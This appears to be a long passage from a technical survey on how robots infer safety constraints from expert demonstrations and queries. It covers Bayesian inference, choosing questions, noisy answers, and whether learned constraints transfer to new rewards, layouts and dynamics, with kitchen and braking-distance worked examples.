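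A robot could use the same procedure by showing someone a planned route instead of a timetable. If the person rejects a route of 64 tiles, the robot can ask about the first 32, then keep halving whichever part contains a hazard until it finds one unsafe tile, which takes six further questions. But while a person can check a timetable by reading it, to judge a route they must know the floor or have a picture that shows everything that matters.

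The list of possible rules must also include the true ones. If the meetings also had to take place in a certain order, there might be no set of rules from the list of 28 pairs that fits all the answers. Tsouros and Stergiou say that the process has collapsed when this happens, but the user at least learns that the list is incomplete.

### Bayesian constraint inference

Counting candidates treats them all as equally plausible, which is often unreasonable. In the kitchen, it implies that each tile of aisle D has a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe, when most kitchen tiles are safe.

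Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a probability for every candidate constraint instead of choosing a single best one. They start with a prior, the probabilities before any evidence, and update it with each observation to get a posterior. Their method, BICRL, can learn from separate state-action pairs as well as full trajectories, so it can use an expert's answer about what to do in one state. It also allows for imperfect experts and uncertain outcomes. The researchers propose using the posterior for active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions.

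Suppose each kitchen tile has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe before the robot sees anything. The first detour shows that at least one of C2, C3 and C4 is unsafe, and this raises the probability for each of them to

0.1 / (1 − 0.9³) = 0.37

The tiles in aisles A and D stay at 0.1. The posterior shows that the three tiles of aisle C are equally suspect, and it shows where further questions would help. The maximum-likelihood algorithm would have to pick one of the three arbitrarily.

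With many tiles or features, the learner cannot list every candidate, so it samples them. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) use an algorithm that picks a feature at random and changes either its status as a constraint or the size of its penalty. If the change makes the evidence more probable, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the change with a probability that falls as the fit worsens. The candidates it visits over many steps approximate the posterior.

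The evidence in this case consists of comparisons. A standard formula gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

Here R is the average reward per step, including the unknown penalties. Papadimitriou and Brown object that the formula ignores how much better A is. Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than brushing against a branch, but a ranking records only the order. They therefore subtract a margin m from R_A. If m is 1, A's reward must exceed B's by one more point to give the same probability, so a large margin pushes the learned penalties further apart.

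Instead of comparing every pair of trajectories, people sort them into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and say roughly how far apart the groups are. Sorting 30 trajectories into three groups of ten provides 300 comparisons. In one simulated test, a moving point had to avoid a region with a penalty of 10 and another with a penalty of 100, and the learner had to infer both penalties from such groups. The method also takes less computation than the game of Kim and colleagues because it doesn't have to train a new policy for each candidate. But the learner does not choose which trajectories to show people.

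Most research on choosing which questions to ask an expert has been about rewards, but the rules it uses to rank questions can also apply to constraints. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* claims to be the first to infer constraints actively over continuous states, though it requests demonstrations instead of asking about states.

### Which question to ask first

One way to rank questions is by how much uncertainty they remove. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities p:

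H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of the posterior before the question minus the average entropy after the answer. For the three candidates in the 5×5 grid, the entropy is 1.58 bits, and asking about X removes 0.92 bits on average. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies information theory to questions about rewards.

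Asking wherever the expert's answer is hardest to predict can be a mistake. Suppose the learner already knows that aisles B and D are both open, and that the expert tosses a coin to choose between them. The learner cannot predict which way the expert will go from C1, but would learn nothing about the constraint from either answer. Expected information gain avoids this mistake because it measures how much the learner's beliefs are expected to change.

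A question can also be informative but useless for the task. Suppose the robot has to go from C1 to C5 again while someone mops tiles B2 to B4. It can take aisle D in six steps or aisle A in eight, but only if every tile on the route is confirmed safe. Finishing the errand earns 20 points, and each step loses 1. The last column shows the expected gain if the robot can ask only one question.

| Question | Information, all candidates equally likely | Information, 10% prior for each tile | Expected gain on this errand |
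|---|---|---|---|
| Is C3 safe? | 0.99 bits | 0.95 bits | 0 |
| Is D3 safe? | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Is all of aisle D safe? | 0.20 bits | 0.98 bits | 8.3 |
| Is all of aisle A safe? | 0.20 bits | 0.98 bits | 7.1 |

The ranking of the questions depends on the prior. If every candidate is equally likely, D3 is the best question because it divides them in half. Under the more realistic prior, D3 is probably safe, so asking about it is less informative than asking about the whole aisle.

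Asking about C3 is informative by either measure but doesn't help with this errand, because aisle C is already known to be blocked somewhere. The same is true of asking about X or Y in the 5×5 grid, as long as the robot only needs shortest paths.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) bases its questions on this kind of practical value. For each state, the learner calculates how much reward its current policy might lose compared with the best policy, under each reward function that could be true. It then asks about the state with the highest value at risk, which is the loss it has only a small chance, such as 5 per cent, of exceeding. In one of the paper's grids, a robot starting from the rightmost states cannot avoid a blue feature. A learner using value at risk does not ask about these states, since no answer could change the route, whereas an earlier method based on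 entropy keeps asking about them. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly criticises the entropy rule because it can favour questions that do little to improve the learner's policy.

The learner can also use the practical value of a question to decide when to stop asking. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a learner that tracks the most reward its current policy could be losing and stops once this is acceptably small. The paper compares two ways of choosing questions. The first always halves the widest range of uncertainty, and the second concentrates on values that matter to the current solution. The first takes less computation but reduces the possible loss more slowly.

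Information with no immediate use can still be worth having, because a robot that asks only about today's errand may have to interrupt someone again tomorrow. Looking only one question ahead causes another problem. The question about D3 scores zero in the table because the robot needs permission for all five tiles in the aisle, and permission for one does not open it. If nobody can answer for the whole aisle, a robot that ranked single tiles this way would have no reason to ask about the first one.

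### The fewest questions that yield a safe plan

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes a robot that has a goal but no plan it knows to be safe. The robot can ask whether it may change particular features of its surroundings, such as a clean carpet or a closed door, and it treats each such change as forbidden until someone permits it. It stops asking when it has a safe plan or can prove that none exists.

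Their main example has three relevant features, which we can turn into kitchen objects. The robot has to move a bowl to fetch a pan. One route to the pan crosses a rug and the other crosses a freshly polished floor. The robot believes it has a 50 per cent chance of being allowed to move the bowl, a 60 per cent chance of being allowed to cross the rug, and the same chance for the polished floor.

If the robot focuses on the plan most likely to be safe and starts with that plan's most promising feature, it asks about the rug first and needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the bowl first lowers the average to 1.7, because both plans depend on the bowl and a "no" ends the search immediately.

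To find the better order in general, the algorithm keeps two lists. The first contains the plans, each described by the features it would change. The second contains the smallest sets of features that would block every plan if they were all forbidden. Here, the bowl blocks everything by itself, and so do the rug and the polished floor together. The robot has a safe plan once every blocking set contains something it may change, and it can give up once every plan contains something it may not. Each feature gets the score

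P(allowed) × (share of blocking sets that contain it) + P(forbidden) × (share of plans that contain it)

The bowl scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the rug scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the robot asks about the bowl. After each answer, the algorithm removes the plans and blocking sets that no longer matter and recalculates the scores.

Using this score can lead to a poor choice of question when success is unlikely. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that it may move the bowl but only 10 per cent sure about each floor. The bowl scores slightly higher, and starting with it takes 2.71 questions on average. The robot would do better to ask about the two floors first, because two refusals would end the search. Zhang, Durfee and Singh therefore offer a second, slower rule that also takes into account how likely a safe plan is and an estimate of how many questions remain. This rule gives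 the better order, which takes 2.09 questions on average.

The researchers tested both rules on random six-by-six grids with five walls and between 10 and 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. On average, both required close to the fewest possible questions and did better than the simpler rules. With 14 carpets, calculating the best question took about 41 seconds, while the two rules took a fraction of that time. The slower rule was also the closest to ideal on a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets, where the algorithm had five seconds to compile its lists and used whatever it had found by then.

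The earlier paper *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) covers a robot that already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. The robot may interrupt the user once to ask about at most k features. It first drops any feature that no optimal plan would change, however the user answers about the others. In an office with several boxes and doors, this eliminates a box and a door far from any useful route.

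From the remaining features, the robot chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much better another question of the same size could have been. Suppose crossing a rug would save six steps and moving a box would save four, and the robot may ask about only one. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the rug is off limits but the box was movable, which gives a regret of four. If it asks about the box, the regret could be six, so it asks about the rug. This rule does not use probabilities, so the robot would ask about the rug even if permission were very unlikely.

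In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, the algorithm always found a question with the smallest worst-case regret. A faster method built the question one plan at a time, adding every feature that the chosen plan would change. It did about as well when the question was short, but worse when the robot had many relevant features to choose from. The difference was largest for questions about four features out of ten. The researchers also considered doors that the robot may open as long as it closes them again. The faster method used both parts of its question on one door, asking whether the robot could open it and whether the robot could leave it open. The better question covered the door and the carpet, because closing the door would take only one extra step.

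Since the robot never changes anything without permission, a badly chosen question wastes time but does not make the robot less safe. This holds only if the list of features is complete and the answers are right. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers another way for people to help, by altering the surroundings so that the robot does less damage. In the kitchen, someone could roll up the rug.

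### Wrong answers

Tsouros and Stergiou assume that the user answers every question correctly, and the robots of Zhang, Durfee and Singh act on whatever reply they get. A single wrong answer can then permanently eliminate the true constraint. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 13 questions about the kitchen is 75 per cent.

Repeating the questions helps if the mistakes are independent.

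| Answers per tile | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance of at least one error in 13 tiles | Total number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 75% | 13 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 31% | 39 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 11% | 65 |

If the learner asks a third time only when the first two answers disagree, it gets the same result as a majority of three but needs about 28 answers instead of 39.

A majority vote treats missing a hazard and avoiding a safe tile as equally serious mistakes. If missing a hazard is worse, the learner can require all three answers to be "safe". The robot would then accept one in a thousand unsafe tiles, but it would wrongly avoid 27 per cent of the safe ones.

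Bayesian inference can use a doubtful answer without discarding any candidate. Before the robot asks any questions, C3 has a 37 per cent chance of being unsafe. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time says it is safe, the probability falls to 6 per cent. A second, independent answer of "safe" reduces it to 0.7 per cent. The robot can then keep asking about only the tiles that are still too uncertain.

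But human errors are often not independent. Someone who does not know that a box contains glasses will say that the robot may move it, however often the robot asks. A camera image that doesn't show the plates will mislead everyone who looks at it. People may also repeat an earlier answer to be consistent. Zhang, Durfee and Singh mention a user who forgets that the robot knows nothing about cats. Such a user might let the robot leave a door open without thinking that the cat could escape.

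If half of the 10 per cent error rate comes from misunderstandings that recur every time and the rest from independent slips, the majority of three answers is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent if all errors were independent. For five answers, the figures are 5.1 and 0.9 per cent. Repeating the question cannot bring the error below 5 per cent. Asking someone else, showing the tile from another angle or asking for a demonstration would help more. Asking about consequences can also help. A person who says that the door may stay open might answer differently if the robot asked whether the cat may leave the room.

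### Exploring instead of asking

Sometimes the robot can find the answer by touch. Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, teach a robot arm tasks such as opening drawers and turning keys. A recording of one movement often leaves it unclear whether an object slides, turns or moves along a surface. People who know a task well make this worse because they touch things no more than they have to, which leaves little evidence of how the object can move.

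The robot therefore repeats the demonstrated movement and adds small exploratory ones, choosing those that best distinguish between the remaining possibilities. If it pushes sideways on a drawer and meets resistance, it rules out sideways movement. People can also correct the robot by hand when it fails. On seven real multi-stage tasks, the robot succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after one demonstration and a few corrections.

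Li and Brock's constraints are facts about how objects move, not rules about what the robot may do. Testing them is acceptable because the arm yields to resistance, a gentle push in the wrong direction does little damage, and a force sensor detects the result immediately. A robot can reasonably explore instead of asking an expert when it can limit the harm, undo what it did and detect the result.

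A stack of plates fails the first two conditions, since the robot would find out that C3 was unsafe by breaking them. Rules about privacy or property usually fail the third. A bedroom door may open easily, and the sensors in the robot's arm will not detect that it should have stayed closed. The robot would record the room as safe to enter, and each further visit would seem to confirm this. Evidence for rules of this kind has to come from a person. Yue and colleagues develop efficient exploration strategies for inverse constraint learning, but their learner still infers what is forbidden from an expert's behaviour.

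## Whether learned constraints hold in new tasks and environments

An expert's demonstrations and answers describe one setting, but a robot usually has to apply the constraint in others. Three kinds of change need separate tests. The reward may change, such as when the robot gets a new errand in the same kitchen. The layout may change, such as when someone moves the plates. The dynamics may change, such as when the floor is wet or someone copies the constraint to a different robot.

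The rule "never enter C3" works for every errand as long as the plates stay on C3. Once they move to B3, the rule forbids a safe tile and allows an unsafe one. "Never enter a tile with plates on it" still works after the move, but may not be enough for a heavy robot that needs two tiles to stop. Parts of the cost that the demonstrations left undetermined, and habits that all the experts shared, may also do no harm until one of these changes occurs.

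### What to measure

In each test, we can compare the learned constraint with the true one and count the missed hazards and the spurious constraints. We can also run a policy that uses the learned constraint, count how often it violates the true one, and compare its reward with that of the best policy that respects the true constraint.

A constraint can have high overall accuracy (the share of states it labels correctly) and still make a dangerous error. Suppose the plates have moved to B3, so 19 of the 20 kitchen tiles are safe.

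| Tiles forbidden | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | Safe tiles forbidden | Safe tiles allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 90% |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 95% |
| B2, B3 and B4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 17 | 90% |

Forbidding nothing gives the highest accuracy because hazards are rare. Forbidding C3 is as accurate as forbidding B2 to B4, but only forbidding B2 to B4 keeps the robot off the plates.

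Counting violations on a single errand can also be misleading. A robot with no constraint now goes from C1 to C5 straight along aisle C in four steps and breaks nothing, but on an errand from B1 to B5 it drives over the plates. A test with a new reward therefore has to include errands where the robot would get more reward by crossing a hazard. When the layout changes, the tester has to count errors on the new map. When the dynamics change, the tester also has to check which states the new machine can still escape from.

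Cho and colleagues scale rewards so that the expert scores 1, and they treat a higher score as evidence that the policy is ignoring the constraint.

### A new reward: constraints and reward corrections

The simplest way to reuse what a learner has inferred is to add a penalty to the new task's reward. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this with learning an explicit constraint. They call the penalty a reward correction. Adding it to the known reward makes the expert's behaviour optimal.

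Reward correction is easier to learn because it combines the constraint and its weight in one function, whereas a method that infers a constraint has to adjust the constraint, its weight and the policy together. In earlier experiments, this simplification did not hurt performance in the original environment. Yue and colleagues derived an upper bound on the number of samples that is lower for corrections by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², apart from constants, where γ is the discount on later rewards. In their grid experiments, γ = 0.7, so the factor is about 11. The extra samples for the constraint are used to estimate which untaken actions would have earned more than the expert's.

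But like any fixed penalty, a correction may be too small in a new environment. In one of their worked examples, a correction of −3 keeps an agent out of a forbidden cell on the shortest route to a goal worth 10 points. When the goal is worth 20 points and some moves have random outcomes, the agent enters the cell. Raising the goal's value by just over 20 per cent would by itself make the agent enter.

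No reward can outweigh a hard constraint in this way. Yue and colleagues prove that an inferred hard constraint still blocks an unsafe action in the new environment if that action would have beaten the expert's behaviour in both environments. The guarantee therefore covers C3 when a new errand again makes C3 a tempting shortcut, but not a second stack of plates in aisle A that no demonstrated errand gave the expert a reason to cross.

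Yue and colleagues tested both approaches on four seven-by-seven grids. In the new versions, the reward at the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent. The corrections converged faster on the original grids but produced unsafe policies on the new ones. With the inferred constraints, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's. The researchers also tested a simulated running robot that had to stay out of one area, raising the rewards by 10 per cent and adding noise to the observations. The correction also failed to keep the robot safe, and the constraint transferred better.

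These experiments changed the reward and another aspect of the environment together. In a separate test with a soft limit on one of the grids, the researchers changed only the reward:

| Reward at the goal | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Inferred constraint | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

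Soft limits are less robust to new dynamics. Suppose that crossing a certain cell has a true cost of 1, the limit is 0.8, and there is no discounting. A learner that estimates the cost at 0.85 will also avoid the cell, so the demonstrations do not reveal its mistake. Now suppose that the move into the cell succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. The true expected cost is 0.9, still over the limit, but the learner calculates 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 and allows the move.

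For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues also bound the reward lost when the dynamics change. The bound grows with the error in the learned cost and with the difference between the two environments. It holds only for policies that visit every permitted state reasonably often. They leave more complex robotic tasks and large language models to future work.

### Separating the task from the constraint

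A learned penalty can transfer better if the learner gives it a new weight for each task. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, do this without knowing the expert's reward. They specify only which features the task reward may depend on.

Their algorithm uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a single reward that explains all of the expert's behaviour. It then looks for the task reward that comes closest to producing this behaviour using only the permitted features. Whatever remains of the overall reward becomes the constraint's cost. For example, a robot has to carry an object on a tray without letting the object tilt by more than 15 degrees. The permitted task features are the positions of the tray and the goal, which can explain why the tray moves towards the goal but not why the robot keeps the object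 upright, so the cost captures that part of the behaviour.

For a new task, the algorithm sets the limit at the highest cost of any demonstrated action, so every demonstrated action is within the limit. Constrained reinforcement learning then sets the weight on the cost, which avoids the problem with a fixed correction of −3.

In a simulated tray task, Jang and colleagues gave the learner 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. They then tested it with three types of object, and in half of the tests they drew the start and goal positions at random instead of keeping them close to those in the demonstrations. Different objects slide and tip differently, so the tests covered new dynamics as well as new goals. Across three simulated tasks, they report success rates in new scenarios up to 72 per cent higher than the next best method's. They also tried the method on a real robot arm that carried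 a tray and followed a wall.

The division depends on the chosen features. If speed is not a task feature, a shared habit of moving slowly goes into the cost as a spurious constraint.

### A new layout: rules about order

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the temporal-logic rules that ILCL learns transfer to newly generated environments.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | New environments |
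|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red; avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Regions of different number, size and position in a larger area |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | As above |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at the right stages | 100, with holes tilted by up to 10° | Holes tilted by 45° or 90° in either direction |

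The researchers used the learned rule to train a new policy in each new environment, then measured the share of runs that broke the true rule at any step. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every task. The five earlier methods, which included reward decomposition and the multi-task game of Kim and colleagues, had violation rates above 85.9 per cent in the new environments, except for Hier-AIRL in the wiping task. Hier-AIRL, which learns behaviour in several stages, had a modest rate there, but it often got stuck at the start and earned little reward.

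This comparison does not show that reward decomposition transfers badly in general. Like the game of Kim and colleagues, reward decomposition scores each state and action separately, so it cannot express "avoid blue until reaching green" unless the state records whether the robot has reached green. The earlier methods already did much worse than ILCL in their training environments. In the first navigation task, ILCL broke the rule in at most 32.5 per cent of training runs, and the best earlier method broke it at least twice as often. A fairer test of transfer would use a rule that all the methods can represent.

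ILCL's own violation rate was still 63.3 per cent for the peg in the new environments. A high rate can mean that the formula is wrong or that the policy fails to obey it. To separate these causes, Cho and colleagues examined 1,000 runs that obeyed an example of the learned formula in each task, and checked them against the true rule:

| Task | Runs that broke the true rule | Reward relative to the expert |
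|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation 2 | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping | 0% | 0.97 |
| Inserting a peg | 11.2% | 0.95 |

Much of the trouble with the peg therefore seems to come from training the policy. Cho and colleagues explain that their training method treats the formula as a soft constraint, so the policy may violate it to get more reward. Many of the violations were also slight, and a whole run counted as a violation if it had a single bad step.

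The learned formula for the first navigation task was close to the true rule, which required the robot to stay more than 0.2 from red at all times and more than 0.25 from blue until it came within 0.08 of green. The learned distances were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081, respectively. But the learned formula put the ban on red inside the "until" clause. Read literally, it places no restriction on a robot that starts in the green region, even if the robot later enters red. Tests in which no run starts in the green region would not reveal this error.

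All the methods received features related to the true rule, such as the distance to the nearest red region. A rule based on such features can still apply when the hazard moves, whereas a rule based on coordinates, like the ban on C3, still covers the old location. Similarly, the driving constraints that Lindner and colleagues learned carried over to a new route because they referred to events such as speeding.

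Cho and colleagues also transferred the rule for the peg from simulation to a real arm, which inserted the peg into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees. They used the same rule each time, but each experiment still required four hours of policy training.

### New dynamics: states that are already past saving

Changing the dynamics raises another difficulty, because the inferred constraint may already depend on the expert's machine. Suppose a driver steers through a forest without hitting any trees. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a tree has not crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent a crash. Control theorists distinguish the failure set, which contains the states in which the car has crashed, from the backward reachable tube, which also contains every state from which a crash is unavoidable.

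*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that a learner cannot tell from demonstrations whether the expert had to avoid only the failure set or the whole tube. An expert who must avoid only the failure set still cannot enter the tube, because failure would follow, and an expert who must avoid the whole tube also avoids the failure set. Both rules therefore allow the same policies, so the best policies for any given reward are also the same.

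The paper then shows that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube under ideal conditions. In the first round, the learner has no constraint and acts randomly enough to reach every state. The expert also acts with some randomness and reaches every state outside the tube but none inside it. An ideal classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's gives each state s the score

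c(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ is the share of time spent in the state. The score is infinite inside the tube, where the expert's share is zero, and finite everywhere else. With several tasks, no single expert has to reach every safe state, but the experts together still do.

The researchers tested this with two versions of a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. Both drifted forwards at a speed of 0.6, and a disturbance such as wind could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 and the other by only 0.7. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could reverse at 0.9, fast enough to overcome the disturbance. The less agile car could reverse at only 0.1, so a collision could become unavoidable well before it happened.

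The researchers trained experts on about 200 combinations of start and goal, ran the algorithm of Kim and colleagues for five rounds, and calculated the true tubes separately. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the constraint for the less agile car was larger. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the experts rarely visited.

They also suggest why earlier work seemed to show that the method recovers the hazard itself. Many experiments used agile machines, for which the failure set and the tube are nearly the same. In simulations by Yang and Sibai, the obstacle and the tube are identical for a point robot, because it can stop instantly. For an inverted pendulum, which has momentum, the learned constraint also covered states that led to failure.

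### Braking distances on dry and wet roads

A following distance is a familiar constraint that depends on dynamics. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a motorway, which need larger gaps in bad weather and at high speed. We can calculate the effect for a car approaching a stationary lorry. At speed v, with braking deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

Suppose the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second on a dry road and by 4 on a wet one.

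| Speed | Distance needed, dry road | Distance needed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

The failure set is the same on both roads and contains only contact with the lorry, but the tubes differ. If all the demonstrations come from dry roads, no expert travelling at 20 metres per second is closer than 25 metres to the lorry, so the learner forbids being closer at that speed. On a wet road, a controller that checks only the current state against this constraint may wait until the gap is 25 metres before braking. The car then hits the lorry at about 14 metres per second (51 kilometres an hour). The constraint matches the dry-road tube exactly, but on the wet road it fails to forbid the states between the two stopping distances.

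The result is different if a planner accounts for the wet road and keeps the car outside the learned set for the whole trip. Suppose the car starts braking at 40 metres. When the gap has fallen to 10 metres, it is still moving at 12.6 metres per second, the fastest speed the dry-road constraint allows at that distance. Because the car brakes more weakly on the wet road, it breaks the constraint immediately afterwards. The planner can predict this and must start braking at 50 metres, the correct distance, to avoid it. A constraint learned from an agile machine can therefore be safe for a less agile one if the planner looks far enough ahead and uses the new dynamics.

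A constraint learned on wet roads makes the car over-cautious on dry ones. At a distance of 30 metres, it allows only 15.5 metres per second, although the car could stop from 21.9. The forbidden area may even block every route to the goal, so that the planner finds no solution.

The paper on reachable tubes draws the same conclusions about moving from a very agile machine to a less agile one and the reverse. It also claims that a constraint from a moderately agile machine makes a less agile one over-cautious, but this does not follow from its assumption that the less agile machine's tube contains the other machine's. A machine outside its own tube can avoid failure indefinitely, so it never has to enter that tube or the smaller one inside it. The constraint therefore rules out nothing the machine could safely do, as on the wet road. Over-caution could still arise if neither tube contained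 the other, for example if one car had better brakes and the other had better steering. The researchers derived these conclusions mathematically and did not drive one simulated car with the other's constraint.

A robot that knows the true constraint can still violate it if it plans with the wrong dynamics. A planner that knows only that the car must not touch the lorry, but believes the road is dry, will also brake at 25 metres, which is too late if the road is wet. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses this separate problem with an algorithm that trains a policy to respect a known constraint under the worst case in a range of possible dynamics. A tester who sees violations after a transfer therefore has to check the planner's dynamics model as well as the learned constraint.

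### Separating the hazard from the machine

The reachable-tube paper suggests learning one constraint for each of several machines, then forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. For the two roads, those are just the states forbidden on the dry road, so the wet-road demonstrations add nothing. The proposal helps more when neither tube contains the other. For example, a car with good brakes can show that a short gap is safe when there is no room to swerve, and a car with good steering can show that a fast approach is safe when there is room. The learner could also choose which dynamics to observe, as active methods choose environments.

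With this approach, a hazard missing from one machine's constraint is also missing from the combined constraint. Taking the minimum of separately learned constraints in the kitchen has the same weakness.

Another suggestion is to use features that do not depend on the dynamics. If the constraint can depend on the gap to the lorry but not on speed, drivers who creep up and park behind it show that short gaps are allowed, and only contact remains forbidden. This rule applies on any road, but the planner has to calculate the braking distance. A constraint that contains the tube avoids this calculation and leaves fewer policies to search, as long as the robot has the same dynamics as the machine in the demonstrations.
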